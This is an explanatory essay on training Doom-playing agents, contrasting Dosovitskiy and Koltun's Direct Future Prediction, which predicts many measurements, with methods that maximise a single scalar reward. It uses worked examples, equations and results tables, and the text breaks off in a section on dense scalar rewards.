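# Predicting Many Future Measurements or Maximising One Reward: What Should Train a Game-Playing Agent?

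## How a game-playing agent learns from feedback

A program learning to play the first-person shooter *Doom* receives, about nine times a second, a picture of the scene in front of its character and the character's current health, ammunition and number of monsters killed. The designer must decide what the program should learn from. One option is to combine these numbers into a single score, the reward, and train the program to collect as much of it as possible. Another is to train it to predict each number at several future moments and then pick the action with the best predicted results. A third is to keep the reward as the goal and add predictions only as extra training.

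In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) argued from experiments in Doom that training an agent to predict many quantities produces a better player than training it on a single reward. Two years later, in *TD or Not TD*, both were part of a group that reported about the same scores with a single reward (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018). Understanding the disagreement requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act by trial and error.

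### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the game it plays. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation (the image and the numbers), picks an action, such as turning left while shooting, and receives a reward $r_t$, which is one number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run of the game, from the start to the character's death or the time limit.

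A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, so what matters is the return: the total reward that follows a given moment. Over a long episode that total can grow very large, and there are two usual ways to rein it in. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can shrink later rewards, or the sum can simply stop after a horizon of τ steps:

$$R_t^{\gamma} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k} \qquad\qquad R_t^{\tau} = \sum_{k=0}^{\tau} r_{t+k}$$

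Here *T* is the last step of the episode. Amiranashvili and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their discounted value-learning agents. With that setting, a reward 32 steps away counts for about 72% of its full value, and one 200 steps away for about 13%. With a horizon of 32 steps instead, every reward within those steps counts in full and later rewards are ignored.

The action-value function gives the return to expect, on average, if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows policy π from then on:

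$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat{R}_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big]$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ stands for either kind of return. An agent with an accurate *Q* can act by comparing its available actions and taking the one with the highest value. Doom can produce far too many different images for a lookup table, so a neural network estimates the values, and training moves its estimates toward better ones. Agents of this kind begin with purely random actions and reduce the random share as training goes on. If they always took the current favourite, they would never find out where the alternatives lead.

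### Sparse rewards and the problem of credit

Tasks differ in how often they give the agent reward. Both groups ran their Doom experiments on ViZDoom, a research version of the game whose standard tasks include clear examples of sparse and dense feedback. My Way Home has sparse feedback. According to the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, part of the platform's documentation, the agent receives +1 for reaching a green vest somewhere in a set of connected rooms, and otherwise only −0.0001 per tick of the game clock. The feedback is dense in Deadly Corridor, where the agent gains or loses reward whenever its distance to the vest at the far end of a corridor changes.

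Sparse feedback makes learning hard for an untrained agent. In the sparsest task that Amiranashvili and colleagues built, a maze that holds only two health kits at a time, an agent acting at random picks up a kit, and so earns a reward, once every 6,440 steps on average, which is more than twelve full episodes.

Delayed rewards are a separate difficulty. Suppose the character kills a monster at step 400 with ammunition it picked up at step 150. The reward for the kill doesn't show that the pickup mattered or that most of the 249 actions in between didn't. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Their simplest example is a small branching path where the first choice alone determines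 the outcome, but the reward comes only at the end. Luck adds to the difficulty, because a bad action sometimes precedes a good result. Each action also affects a smaller part of the outcome as the environment becomes more complex.

Designers often respond by adding intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping, but denser feedback can still be misleading. In one version of their health-gathering task, Amiranashvili and colleagues set the reward to the change in the character's health. Health drops by 6 points every eighth step regardless of what the agent does, so the agent is penalised for any action it takes on that step. A health kit normally restores 20 points, but health cannot exceed 100, so a kit collected at 95 gives only a quarter of the usual reward.

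### Two ways to build a training target

To improve its estimate of a return, a network needs a target, a number to move the estimate toward. A Monte Carlo target is the return that actually followed: the agent plays on, records the rewards and adds them up. A temporal-difference (TD) target uses real rewards for the first *n* steps only and fills in the rest with the network's own current estimate *V* of what is still to come:

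$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^{n} V(s_{t+n})$$

Correcting one estimate with another in this way goes by the name of bootstrapping.

An invented four-step fight illustrates both. It uses the reward formula that Amiranashvili and colleagues used for combat, $r = f + \Delta h/60 + \Delta a/20$, where *f* is the number of monsters killed during the step, Δ*h* is the change in health and Δ*a* is the change in ammunition. A kill therefore earns the same reward as gaining 60 points of health or 20 rounds. The discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends after step 3. The column of estimates shows what a half-trained network might output.

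| Step | What happens | Reward | Network's estimate *V* | Monte Carlo target | One-step TD target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | turns toward a monster | 0 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1 | fires and misses (ammunition −1) | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 2 | takes a fireball (health −12) | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 3 | fires and kills (frag +1, ammunition −1) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For step 0, the Monte Carlo target is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.81 × (−0.20) + 0.729 × 0.95 = 0.49. The TD target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27.

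If the last shot misses, the Monte Carlo target for the opening turn falls from 0.49 to −0.24, although the turn was just as good as before. The TD target stays at 0.27, but it is only as good as the estimate it uses. With an untrained network that outputs 0 everywhere, the TD target for the turn would be 0, and a kill would raise the target for step 3 alone. The network would have to learn from that before the credit could move back to step 2 on another pass through the fight, then to step 1, and so on.

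Long Monte Carlo sums accumulate a lot of this kind of randomness. A finite horizon limits it but can exclude the outcome that made an action worthwhile. Without discounting, the return from step 0 is 0.70 if the horizon includes the kill (τ = 3) and −0.25 if it ends one step earlier (τ = 2).

TD also has the practical advantage of updating an estimate before the final outcome is known. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but, after 25 minutes, is stuck in traffic with an estimated 25 minutes left. A TD learner immediately shifts the original estimate toward 50 minutes, while a Monte Carlo learner has to wait until she is home to update it.

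Neither kind of target has to involve reward. A network can also learn to predict the character's health eight steps from now, using the health observed eight steps later as the target. If one agent in the Doom results learns to predict many measurements from real outcomes and its rival learns to predict a single return by TD, they differ in both what they predict and how their targets are produced, so we cannot tell from a gap between their scores which difference is responsible.

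### Doom as a test bed

Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) introduced *ViZDoom*, a platform based on the shooter game Doom, because earlier research on shooter games had given programs information that human players usually cannot see, such as the positions of walls and enemies. ViZDoom provides the screen image and direct access to some game variables, such as health and ammunition. Doom normally runs at 35 frames a second, but the platform can render nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames a second on one processor core. It can also pause the game until the agent has chosen an action. Researchers can create their own maps, rules and rewards.

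Dosovitskiy and Koltun had their agent choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it on the frames between. Each step lasts 114 milliseconds, so an episode of 525 steps lasts a minute of game time unless the character's health reaches zero first. The standard version of their network receives a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so a monster that leaves the picture is no longer in the network's input. They tested it in four scenarios.

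| Scenario | Task | Measurements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | collect plentiful health kits in a square room while health steadily drains | health | 8 |
| Navigation | the same drain in a maze, with poison vials to avoid | health | 8 |
| Battle | fight monsters in a simple maze, gathering health kits and ammunition | health, ammunition, frags | 256 |
| Battle 2 | the same in a more complicated maze | health, ammunition, frags | 256 |

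Each action is a combination of buttons. Basic and Navigation have three buttons (move forward, turn left and turn right), which gives 2³ = 8 actions. The two Battle scenarios have eight (four directions of movement, two of turning, run and shoot), which gives 2⁸ = 256 actions, some of them pointless, such as turning left and right at once. The Battle scenarios also have many monsters, which throw fireballs, and sparse supplies. For Basic and Navigation, the researchers report average health at the end of an episode. For the Battle scenarios, they report average frags, meaning monsters killed, although the agent's training goal there also includes health and ammunition.

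The scenario names are easy to confuse. In ViZDoom's Basic scenario, the agent shoots a single monster across a room, but Dosovitskiy and Koltun use the name Basic for a health-gathering task. Their Navigation scenario is ViZDoom's Health Gathering Supreme. Amiranashvili and colleagues add a "basic health gathering" task, set in the Navigation maze with sixteen kits and no poison.

A network that trains in one maze may learn the look of its walls instead of anything general about mazes. To check for this, Dosovitskiy and Koltun made 100 versions of the Battle and Battle 2 mazes with random surface textures, using 90 for training and 10 for testing, with no texture in both groups. An agent trained only in the plain Battle maze averaged 33.6 frags there but 3.9 in the textured test versions, where an agent trained on textured mazes averaged 22.6. Scores from the plain and textured mazes are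 therefore not comparable, and several of the study's key experiments use the textured ones. LevDoom, a later benchmark listed on the Farama Foundation's *Third-party environments* page, applies the same idea by varying textures, obstacles and other features over five levels of difficulty.

### Three uses of a measurement

A measurement such as health can enter an agent's training in three places, and a designer can choose each one independently of the others.

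The network can take the agent's current health as an input along with the image. It can then learn that a health kit is worth a detour when health is at 20 points and worthless when it is at 100.

The network can be trained to predict what the agent's health will be some steps later, with its weights adjusted based on its errors. A network that predicts health well has probably learned to recognise health kits and fireballs in the image, which may help it with other tasks, whether or not staying healthy is a goal.

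And it can be part of the objective, so that the agent prefers actions that raise it.

The Doom experiments combine these uses differently. In a maze task of Kempka and colleagues, health was only an input. The agent earned a point for every tick it survived, lost 100 for dying, and received shaping rewards for picking up health kits and avoiding poison, but the reward did not include health itself. In the Battle task of Amiranashvili and colleagues, health, ammunition and frags were inputs and also part of the reward, but the network predicted only the combined return, not the separate measurements. Direct Future Prediction, the method of Dosovitskiy and Koltun, uses the measurements as inputs, as prediction targets and in the objective. Its objective in Battle is nearly the same as Amiranashvili and colleagues' 2018 reward. After rescaling, a kill is worth 60 points of health in both, but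 it is worth 15 rounds of ammunition in Direct Future Prediction and 20 in the 2018 reward.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested an agent whose network no longer received current measurements as input, but kept the measurements as prediction targets and in the objective. The average in the textured Battle mazes fell from 22.6 frags to 19.4, and they concluded that the input helps but isn't crucial. Differences in this input can still distort a comparison between methods. When Amiranashvili and colleagues re-ran A3C, one of the TD-based rivals in the 2016 study, it scored far better in Doom than it had in that study. They attributed the improvement to using 20 steps of real rewards in their TD targets instead of 5, and to giving their network the measurements as input.

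## The case for predicting many measurements

The idea that an agent could learn to act by predicting the results of its actions was decades old when researchers tried it in *Doom*. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart analysed it in 1992, in *Forward Models: Supervised Learning with a Distal Teacher*. In supervised learning, a network receives inputs paired with correct answers and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Nobody can give a game-playing agent the correct action for every situation, but the agent can observe what its actions lead to. It can use those results as the correct answers, learn to predict them, and choose the action with the best predicted result.

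As Dosovitskiy and Koltun summarise that analysis, the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised learning should depend on the environment. Reinforcement learning may be more efficient if the only feedback is a sparse scalar reward, while supervised learning can have the advantage if feedback is frequent and has many dimensions. Richard Sutton argued in 1988 that TD learning is the better choice when many steps pass between a prediction and its outcome, but Dosovitskiy and Koltun point out that his analysis assumed a sparse scalar reward.

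Dosovitskiy and Koltun limit their claim to certain environments. In a board game, the final result may be the only feedback a player gets. A character in Doom, by contrast, has a health level, an ammunition count and a kill count at every moment, which they consider closer to the situation of an animal learning to move around in the world.

### Horde: many predictions from one stream of experience

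Sutton himself later worked on learning many predictions at once. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, started from the observation that a value function answers a question about the future, namely how much reward will follow. Nothing in the mathematics requires the quantity to be reward. They defined a general value function, which can ask about anything the agent can sense:

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\big], \qquad G_t=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k)+z(S_T)$$

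Four functions specify the question. The policy π determines how the agent behaves after action *a*. The function *r* gives the amount to add at each step, and *z* gives the amount to add at the end. The function γ gives the probability of continuing in each situation, so it determines the time *T* at which the counting stops. For example, we can ask how many more moves a game will last by setting *r* to 1 and *z* to 0 and stopping the count when the game ends. An ordinary value function is the special case in which all four functions come from the task.

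Horde assigns each question to a separate small learner, which Sutton and colleagues call a demon. Some demons predict what will happen under a given policy, while others learn a policy that maximises their quantity. All of them learn by TD from the same stream of experience, even when the robot is following a quite different policy from the one a demon is learning about.

The researchers tried this on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One demon learned to predict how soon the robot would reach a wall. Another learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet, then corrected its predictions when the researchers suspended the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

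Their third experiment is the most relevant to efficiency. The robot spun back and forth at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, or a little under three hours. Eight demons used this experience to learn to maximise a different sensor reading each, and all eight ended with near-optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. Learning in parallel halved the experience required, and adding more demons would have required no extra driving.

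Some of the same researchers increased the number of predictions in a follow-up. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (2012), Modayil, White and colleagues had a robot make thousands of accurate predictions ten times a second about all of its sensors and many internal variables, at several time-scales.

Horde shows that one stream of experience can support many predictions, but it is weaker evidence that those predictions help an agent act. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that they had made only suggestive comments about how to use the knowledge, and when their robot did act on it, a single demon controlled the robot. Each demon also had its own weights and worked from input features that the researchers had fixed in advance, so learning to predict one sensor could not improve the features used to predict another. In Dosovitskiy and Koltun's method, a single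 network learns features from all the predictions together, and the agent uses several predictions to choose each action.

### Two arguments from Dosovitskiy and Koltun

Dosovitskiy and Koltun give two reasons to replace the scalar reward with a stream of measurements. The first is that measurements provide frequent and varied supervision, which they say can stabilise and speed up training.

The variety of measurements matters even when the reward is not sparse. In the Battle objective, gaining 12 points of health adds 0.2, and so does picking up three rounds of ammunition. A network trained only on the total receives the same number in both cases and needs many examples to learn which objects in the image produced it. Separate targets for health and ammunition distinguish the two events immediately. Events can also cancel out in the total, which does not change if the character makes a kill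 but loses 60 points of health doing so.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun's second reason is that the goal can change. A scalar reward fixes the relative worth of health, ammunition and kills before training begins, so the values the agent learns depend on those weights. An agent that predicts each measurement separately can apply new weights when it chooses an action. They also trained agents with random weights in every episode, and these agents scored nearly as well as one trained for the standard Battle goal.

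Both arguments depend on the goal being expressible in terms of future measurements, a condition the researchers acknowledge. Health and kills meet it because the game displays them. A designer who wanted the agent to explore unfamiliar rooms would first need a measurement of exploration.

### How much information a reward carries

Dosovitskiy and Koltun did not calculate how much more an agent could learn from measurements than from a reward. Researchers working on language models have since made a related calculation, most clearly in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). The paper is mainly about LoRA, a technique that adapts a large language model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that very small additions were enough for reinforcement learning, and suggests that this is because such training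 gives the model little information to store.

In supervised training, a language model has a target for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, it writes a whole answer and then receives one score. The training method, known as policy gradient, computes an update of the form

$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

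where τ stands for the whole episode. *S* is the change to the network's weights that would make the same episode more likely. The advantage, Adv, is a single number that says how much better or worse the episode scored than expected. *S* depends on what the model did and on its current weights, which were already known. Anything the update reveals about the unknown reward function *R* must therefore come through Adv:

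$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}) \lesssim \log_2 B$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function. *H* is the entropy of the advantage, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and *B* is the number of values it can take. If an answer can only succeed or fail, the limit is one bit per episode, which is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the episode or the size of the network.

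In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so training could supply at most about 320,000 bits of information. The smallest version of LoRA had about three million trainable parameters, nearly ten times that number, and learned as well as a model with all its parameters trained. This result is consistent with the argument, but the experiment did not directly measure how much the model learned.

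*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average falls to about 0.47 bits. An agent that never succeeds learns nothing from such a reward, which is another form of the sparse-reward problem. The essay estimates that a language model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of its initial training on text, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens when it practises long chains of reasoning. It warns that these are upper limits, that rewards for partial success could carry more, and that some bits are more useful than others.

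*SRPO* (2026) makes the same comparison in general terms: a reward at the end of an episode gives a fixed amount of information however long the episode lasts, while feedback at every step gives an amount that grows with the episode's length. It reports that methods with feedback on every token reach equal performance with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. In those methods, however, a model supplies a target for each token, and a Doom agent has nothing comparable.

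In Doom, predicting many measurements gives an agent more information than a scalar reward does, but the advantage is much smaller than the language-model figures would suggest. The limit of one bit per episode applies to tasks with a single reward at the end. In Battle, health, ammunition and kills change throughout an episode, so an agent with a scalar reward can receive informative numbers at many of its 525 steps. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's Direct Future Prediction (DFP) has 18 target numbers for each step where competing methods have one reward, but the 18 overlap heavily because the change in health over 32 steps includes the change over the first 16.

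Thinking Machines also restrict their claim to policy gradient methods. They note that an algorithm trained to predict its observations could learn more from each episode. DFP predicts only a few selected observations, but it benefits in the same way.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on why reinforcement learning improves language models so quickly, centres on the claim that more information is useful only if it concerns the task. A reward provides few bits, all of them about success, while predicting every token provides far more, most of them about details that don't affect the outcome. A few relevant bits are enough for a model that already knows a great deal. According to the essay, the shortage is most damaging in games, where an agent starts from nothing and must learn even to see and move from its reward.

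Measurements fit this account well. The designers of the Battle task chose health, ammunition and frags because the goal consists of them, so most of the extra information is relevant. Predicting the whole next image would provide many more bits, but much of that information would describe irrelevant details such as the walls. Dosovitskiy and Koltun had a more practical reason for not trying it. The methods of 2016 could not predict complete images of a realistic three-dimensional scene.

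*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that even a dense vector of rewards does not help if the rewards are not synchronised with changes in the environment. In Doom, a fireball lowers health as soon as it hits, but the decision that exposed the character may have come two seconds earlier. DFP allows for such delays by predicting each measurement at several future times.

### How Direct Future Prediction works

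The agent's observation at step *t*, written $\mathbf{o}_t$, has two parts: the image, $\mathbf{s}_t$, and a list of current measurements, $\mathbf{m}_t$. In Battle, the measurements are ammunition, health and frags. Dosovitskiy and Koltun concede that the division is somewhat artificial, because an image is also a set of readings. They treat measurements separately because the agent has to predict them and its goals are defined in terms of them.

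**What it predicts.** The network predicts changes in the measurements, at time offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps:

$$\mathbf{f} = \langle \mathbf{m}_{t+\tau_1}-\mathbf{m}_t,\ \dots,\ \mathbf{m}_{t+\tau_n}-\mathbf{m}_t\rangle$$

The longest offset is 3.66 seconds of game time. With three measurements and six offsets, **f** contains 18 numbers. The researchers divide ammunition by 7.5, health by 30 and frags by 1, which are roughly the standard deviations of these quantities when an agent acts at random. Without this scaling, errors in health, which can change by tens of points, would far outweigh errors in frags.

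**How it scores a future.** The objective is a weighted sum, with the weights in the goal vector **g**:

$$u(\mathbf{f};\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{f}$$

Only the predictions for 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead affect the choice of action, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The three shorter offsets serve only as training targets. The standard Battle goal also weights the measurements, with 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for frags.

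These weights produce a kind of discounting. A kill at step 5 is included in the totals at 8, 16 and 32 steps, so it counts 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. A kill at step 12 counts 1.5, one at step 20 counts 1, and one at step 40 counts 0. Dosovitskiy and Koltun note that their formulation includes ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case, since a scalar reward can serve as the measurement and the goal vector can encode exponential discounting.

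**How it chooses.** A network *F* with weights θ takes the observation and the goal and predicts **f** for every available action. The agent picks the action whose prediction scores best:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbf{g}^{\top}F(\mathbf{o}_t,a,\mathbf{g};\theta)$$

Each action lasts only one step, but the predictions extend up to 32 steps ahead, so they depend on what the agent does afterwards. A prediction for "turn left" estimates what usually follows when the agent turns left and then carries on as it has recently been playing. The network takes the goal as an input because an agent whose goal favours health will behave differently over the next few seconds from one whose goal favours kills, and so get different results.

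**The network.** Three modules process the inputs separately. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, turns the picture into 512 numbers, and two smaller networks turn the measurements and the goal into 128 numbers each. The combined list of 768 numbers then feeds two streams. The expectation stream *E* predicts the average future over all actions. The action stream *A* predicts how each action differs from that average. For action *i*, the final prediction is

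$$\mathbf{p}_i = E + \big(A_i - \bar{A}\big)$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the mean of the action stream's outputs over all the actions. Subtracting the mean forces the action stream to average zero, so the expectation stream has to account for everything the actions have in common.

The split helps because a single action lasts 114 milliseconds and usually changes the next few seconds very little. If a fireball is about to hit, health will fall after almost any of the 256 actions. The expectation stream can learn this once, from every example, so the action stream only has to learn the small differences between actions. Dosovitskiy and Koltun adapted the design from the "dueling" networks of Ziyu Wang and colleagues. Replacing the split with an ordinary prediction layer lowered the average in the textured Battle mazes from 22.6 frags to 16.5.

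**Training.** The agent plays, and the later measurements show what followed each action. This gives a training example with the observation, action and goal as input and the observed changes $\mathbf{f}_i$ as the target. The network learns by reducing its squared error over *N* examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|F(\mathbf{o}_i,a_i,\mathbf{g}_i;\theta)-\mathbf{f}_i\big\|^2$$

These are Monte Carlo targets, so they are correct even when the network is untrained, although they then describe the results of poor play. As the agent improves, its actions have different consequences, and the network has to learn to predict those instead.

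The share of random actions falls on a fixed schedule. Eight copies of the agent play in parallel and store their experience in a memory of the latest 20,000 steps, or about 38 full episodes. After every 64 new steps, the network trains on 64 examples drawn at random from the memory. A small memory quickly discards the results of outdated behaviour, and Dosovitskiy and Koltun saw no harm from its size. Training lasts for 800,000 updates, or 51.2 million steps. That is about 68 days of game time, which their system played in less than a day.

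### One decision, worked through

Suppose the character has low health, a monster is in view, and a health kit lies to the left. The agent compares two actions, "move forward and shoot" and "turn left and run". The numbers are invented, and the differences between the actions are larger than a single step would normally cause. The last column shows the sum of the three offsets, weighted 0.5, 0.5 and 1, after dividing each prediction by its normalising constant.

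| Action | Measurement | Change after 8 steps | After 16 | After 32 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and shoot | ammunition | −1.5 | −3 | −3 | −0.70 |
| Forward and shoot | health | −6 | −12 | −15 | −0.80 |
| Forward and shoot | frags | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.40 |
| Left and run | ammunition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left and run | health | 0 | +15 | +15 | +0.75 |
| Left and run | frags | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.10 |

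For health after shooting, the normalised changes are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.4) + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.80. The kill counts include fractions because they are averages over the possible outcomes of the fight.

With the standard Battle goal, the scores are:

- Forward and shoot: 0.5 × (−0.70) + 0.5 × (−0.80) + 1 × 1.40 = 0.65
- Left and run: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.475

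The agent attacks. Now raise the weight on health from 0.5 to 1 and leave the other two alone:

- Forward and shoot: 0.5 × (−0.70) + 1 × (−0.80) + 1 × 1.40 = 0.25
- Left and run: 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.85

The agent goes for the health kit. The choice switches when the weight on health passes about 0.61.

An agent trained on the combined reward would have learned only the two totals, 0.65 and 0.475. It could not work out the second pair of scores from them, because the totals do not show how much of each came from health. The example keeps the predictions fixed for simplicity. In DFP, the new goal would also be an input to the network and could change the predictions.

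### Results against DQN, A3C and DSR

Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared DFP with three methods that learn from a scalar reward. DQN (deep Q-network), known for playing Atari games, estimates the value of each action from TD targets. A3C trains a policy and a value estimate together while several copies of the agent play in parallel. DSR (deep successor reinforcement learning) predicts which features of the environment the agent will encounter and separately learns how much reward each feature brings.

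The researchers gave every method the same goal, which was to maximise health in Basic and Navigation and the weighted sum of normalised ammunition, health and frags in the two Battle scenarios. They kept DFP's network as close as possible to DQN's so that a better network would not explain the result. DFP, DQN and A3C each trained for about 50 million steps. DSR could process only about a million steps a day, so the researchers ran it only in Basic, for ten days, and did little tuning. They then tested each fully trained model for a million steps.

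| Method | Basic (health) | Navigation (health) | Battle (frags) | Battle 2 (frags) | Training steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 7 million |
| A3C | 97.5 | 59.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 80 million |
| DSR | 4.6 | – | – | – | 1 million |
| DFP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 33.5 | 16.5 | 70 million |

In Basic, where an agent does well if it avoids the walls and keeps moving, DFP and A3C were practically equal. DSR scored very low, but this is weak evidence about the method because DSR trained much less. DFP led A3C by about 25 points of health in Navigation. In Battle it killed six times as many monsters as A3C, and in Battle 2 about two and a half times as many. DFP trained nearly as fast as A3C, while DQN needed about a week for the same number of steps. A larger version of the DFP agent won one track of a Doom competition in 2016.

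Dosovitskiy and Koltun observed that DFP's lead was greatest in the scenarios with three measurements, as they would expect from their first argument. But DFP also won by a wide margin in Navigation, where it had only one measurement, health, so something other than the number of measurements must have helped. It might be the use of real outcomes as targets, the six time offsets, or the measurement input. The size of DFP's lead in Battle is also uncertain, because A3C scored far better in the 2018 re-run.

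The rivals' reward in Battle combined the same three measurements that DFP predicted and could change at any step, so it was not the occasional signal of the first argument either. If the measurements themselves gave DFP its advantage, the benefit must have come largely from keeping them separate. Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this more directly by training a version of DFP to predict only frags. It averaged 10.3 frags in the textured Battle mazes, compared with 22.6 for the full method.

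## The case for a single scalar reward

Direct Future Prediction (DFP) predicts 18 numbers for each action in Battle, but it ranks the actions by one number, the weighted sum of those predictions. Any agent that must choose one action has to rank its options, and if they differ in health, ammunition and kills, the ranking has to trade these against one another. The basic argument for a scalar reward is that if the agent will act on one number anyway, the designer can compute that number first and train the agent on it.

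### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. Richard Sutton, who also worked on Horde, stated it in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It remains a standard starting point, and Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) still introduce reward this way in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of more than 2,000 publications on training environments.

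In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis, which concerns which goals a reward can express. They proposed that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment would also produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Their main practical example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward that was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had given Go programs separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and had great trouble combining them.

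Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several aims, but hold that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also argue that prediction alone cannot be enough for intelligent behaviour, because an agent also needs a way to choose actions. DFP meets this requirement by using its goal vector to choose among actions. It is also consistent with their view of reward, since its objective is a weighted combination of the kind they describe.

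They also consider whether a reward carries too little information to learn from. They answer that an agent can use other signals in its experience, including predictions of its observations, to help it maximise reward. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take. Their hypothesis is therefore compatible with Dosovitskiy and Koltun's first argument, that measurements make training faster and more stable.

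### When separate predictions and a scalar agree

Let **f** be the vector of future changes in the measurements and **g** a fixed goal vector. A scalar agent learns the expected value of the weighted sum $\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{f}$, while an agent like DFP learns the expected value of each entry of **f** and applies the weights afterwards. For a given policy π, the two results are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{f} \mid s,a\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i g_i f_i \,\Big|\, s,a\Big] = \sum_i g_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f_i \mid s,a\big] = \mathbf{g}^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{f} \mid s,a\big]$$

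The middle step uses the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The rule holds even when the measurements depend on one another, as they do in a fight. In this invented example, a kill is worth 1 and a point of health is worth 1/60.

| Result of attacking | Probability | Kills | Change in health | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the fight | 0.6 | 1 | −12 | 0.80 |
| Has to retreat | 0.4 | 0 | −30 | −0.50 |
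| Average | | 0.6 | −19.2 | 0.28 |

A scalar-reward agent averages the last column and gets 0.28. An agent with separate predictions gets 0.6 for kills and −19.2 for health, which combine to the same value, 0.6 − 19.2/60 = 0.28.

With unlimited data and capacity, a network that minimises its squared error predicts exactly these averages. The two agents would then rank every action identically and, if they started from the same policy, improve it in the same way.

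This result also holds with several time offsets. The change in health over 32 steps is the sum of 32 one-step changes, so DFP's Battle objective is an ordinary return. The reward at each step is the weighted change in the measurements, and the weights on the offsets act as the discounting.

The identity describes what the agents know after perfect learning. Real agents have limited data, but that alone would not make their predictions differ. Suppose each agent kept a table with the average result of every action in every situation. Even after only three examples, averaging the totals would give the same number as averaging each measurement separately and adding the averages. The same is true of a least-squares fit to features chosen in advance. If separate targets help a neural network, they must do so by changing how it learns, mainly by changing the features in the layers that all its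 predictions share. Separate targets could also make those features worse if a small network uses capacity on details of ammunition that hardly affect the choice of action.

The equivalence is also incomplete when goals change. The identity holds for every goal vector, but an agent trained on a scalar reward has learned the sum for only one of them.

The identity also fails when the goal is not a weighted sum. Suppose the character has 20 points of health and only has to survive. On the first route, it always loses 15 points. On the second, it has an equal chance of losing nothing or losing 30 points. Expected health is 5 on both routes, so an agent that predicts only average health cannot distinguish them, although the second route kills the character half the time. A scalar reward of 1 for surviving has an expected value of 1 on the first route and 0.5 on the second. The scalar reward is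 therefore more informative than predicted average health, unless the designer adds survival as a measurement.

### A scalar reward can be dense

AlphaZero's reward was both scalar and sparse, but a scalar reward can also change at every step, as it does in Battle. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish between defining the task, which a reward does, and leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it, which a reward can also do.

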